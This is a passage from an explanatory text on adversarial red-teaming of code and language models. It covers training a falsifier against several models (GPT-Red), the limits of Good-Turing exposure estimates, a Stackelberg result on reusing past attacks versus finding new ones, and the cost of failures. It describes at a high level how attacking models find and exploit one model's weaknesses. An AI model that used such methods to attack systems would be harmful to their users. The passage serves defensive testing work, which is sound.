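Wallace and colleagues had the same problem when they trained early versions of GPT-Red against a single model. To fix it, they trained GPT-Red against many models with different strengths, so that no one strategy would work on all of them. In one demonstration, they trained a falsifier against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the falsifier had learned to target each model's own weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues don't report a measure of variety like Tava's, so it is hard to say how much of the loss of variety this training prevents.

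The equivalent for checking code would be to have the falsifier attack programs from several proposers. A falsifier that sees only one proposer's programs can do well by repeatedly testing for that proposer's most common mistakes.

Repetition also makes the Good-Turing estimate too low. If a falsifier makes 500 attacks from the same four classes, and each class appears more than once, the estimated exposure is zero, even if thousands of other classes exist. Revealing them takes attacks from another source, such as a different model, a fuzzer or a person.

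### When reuse wins and when innovation wins

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that reuse eventually wins under four conditions. The number of possible attacks is finite, every open attack has at least some minimum chance ε of discovery in each round, every discovery leads to a working repair, and later changes never undo a repair. For N attacks, the chance that any remain open is then at most δ after

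```
log(N / δ) / ε   rounds
```

Here log is the natural logarithm. The formula also applies to attack classes if each repair covers a whole class. With 100 equally common classes and one attack per round, ε is 0.01, and 761 attacks are enough to close all the classes with 95% probability. For the 10,000 classes with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, ε is the frequency of the rarest class, and the formula gives about 1.2 million attacks. The theorem guarantees success in both cases, but only the first is practical for a falsifier that needs minutes per attack.

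The guarantee weakens when new attacks keep becoming possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that the proposer can eventually close each attack and still always have at least one open. Suppose a team's new features add one attack class a week, and the falsifier has a 10% chance each week of finding each open class. A class then stays open for ten weeks on average, so about ten are open at any time, no matter how long the team keeps going. Doubling the falsifier's weekly chance would halve that number, but a larger archive wouldn't change it.

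| | Reuse tends to win | Innovation tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| The task | It stays the same | New features or new kinds of output keep changing it |
| The fixes | They cover whole classes and last | They stop only the example, or later changes undo them |
| The attack classes | There are few rare ones | There are many rare ones |
| The cost of failure | A low failure rate is acceptable | One failure is enough to do serious harm |

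A sorting function is close to the ideal case for reusing past attacks. Its specification doesn't change, its likely errors fall into a few classes, and a regression test catches any that return. A web browser is close to the worst case, because developers change it every day and an attacker needs only one serious vulnerability. A language model that writes a different program for every request is somewhere between the two. Each program is new, but the model makes many of the same kinds of error, and reusing past attacks can correct those.

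The consequences of a failure can matter more than the exposure. After 500 attacks on 100 equally common classes, the exposure is only 0.7%, but there is still a 49% chance that at least one class remains open. If the proposer writes routine code and someone can repair the occasional bug, 0.7% may be good enough. If an attacker can try thousands of inputs in private and needs only one to work, the 49% is the relevant figure. None of that attacker's attempts are added to the proposer's archive, either.

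Faster repairs help less in that situation than they appear to. Majumdar and Chavan distinguish between finding a weakness before an attacker does and repairing it after an attack. In their numerical experiments, faster repair shortened the time a system stayed compromised but did not make a compromise less likely. This helps when damage grows with time, as it does when a faulty program slowly corrupts a database. If an attacker needs only a moment to copy a password file, faster repair helps little, and the money is better spent on a falsifier that finds new classes before attackers do.
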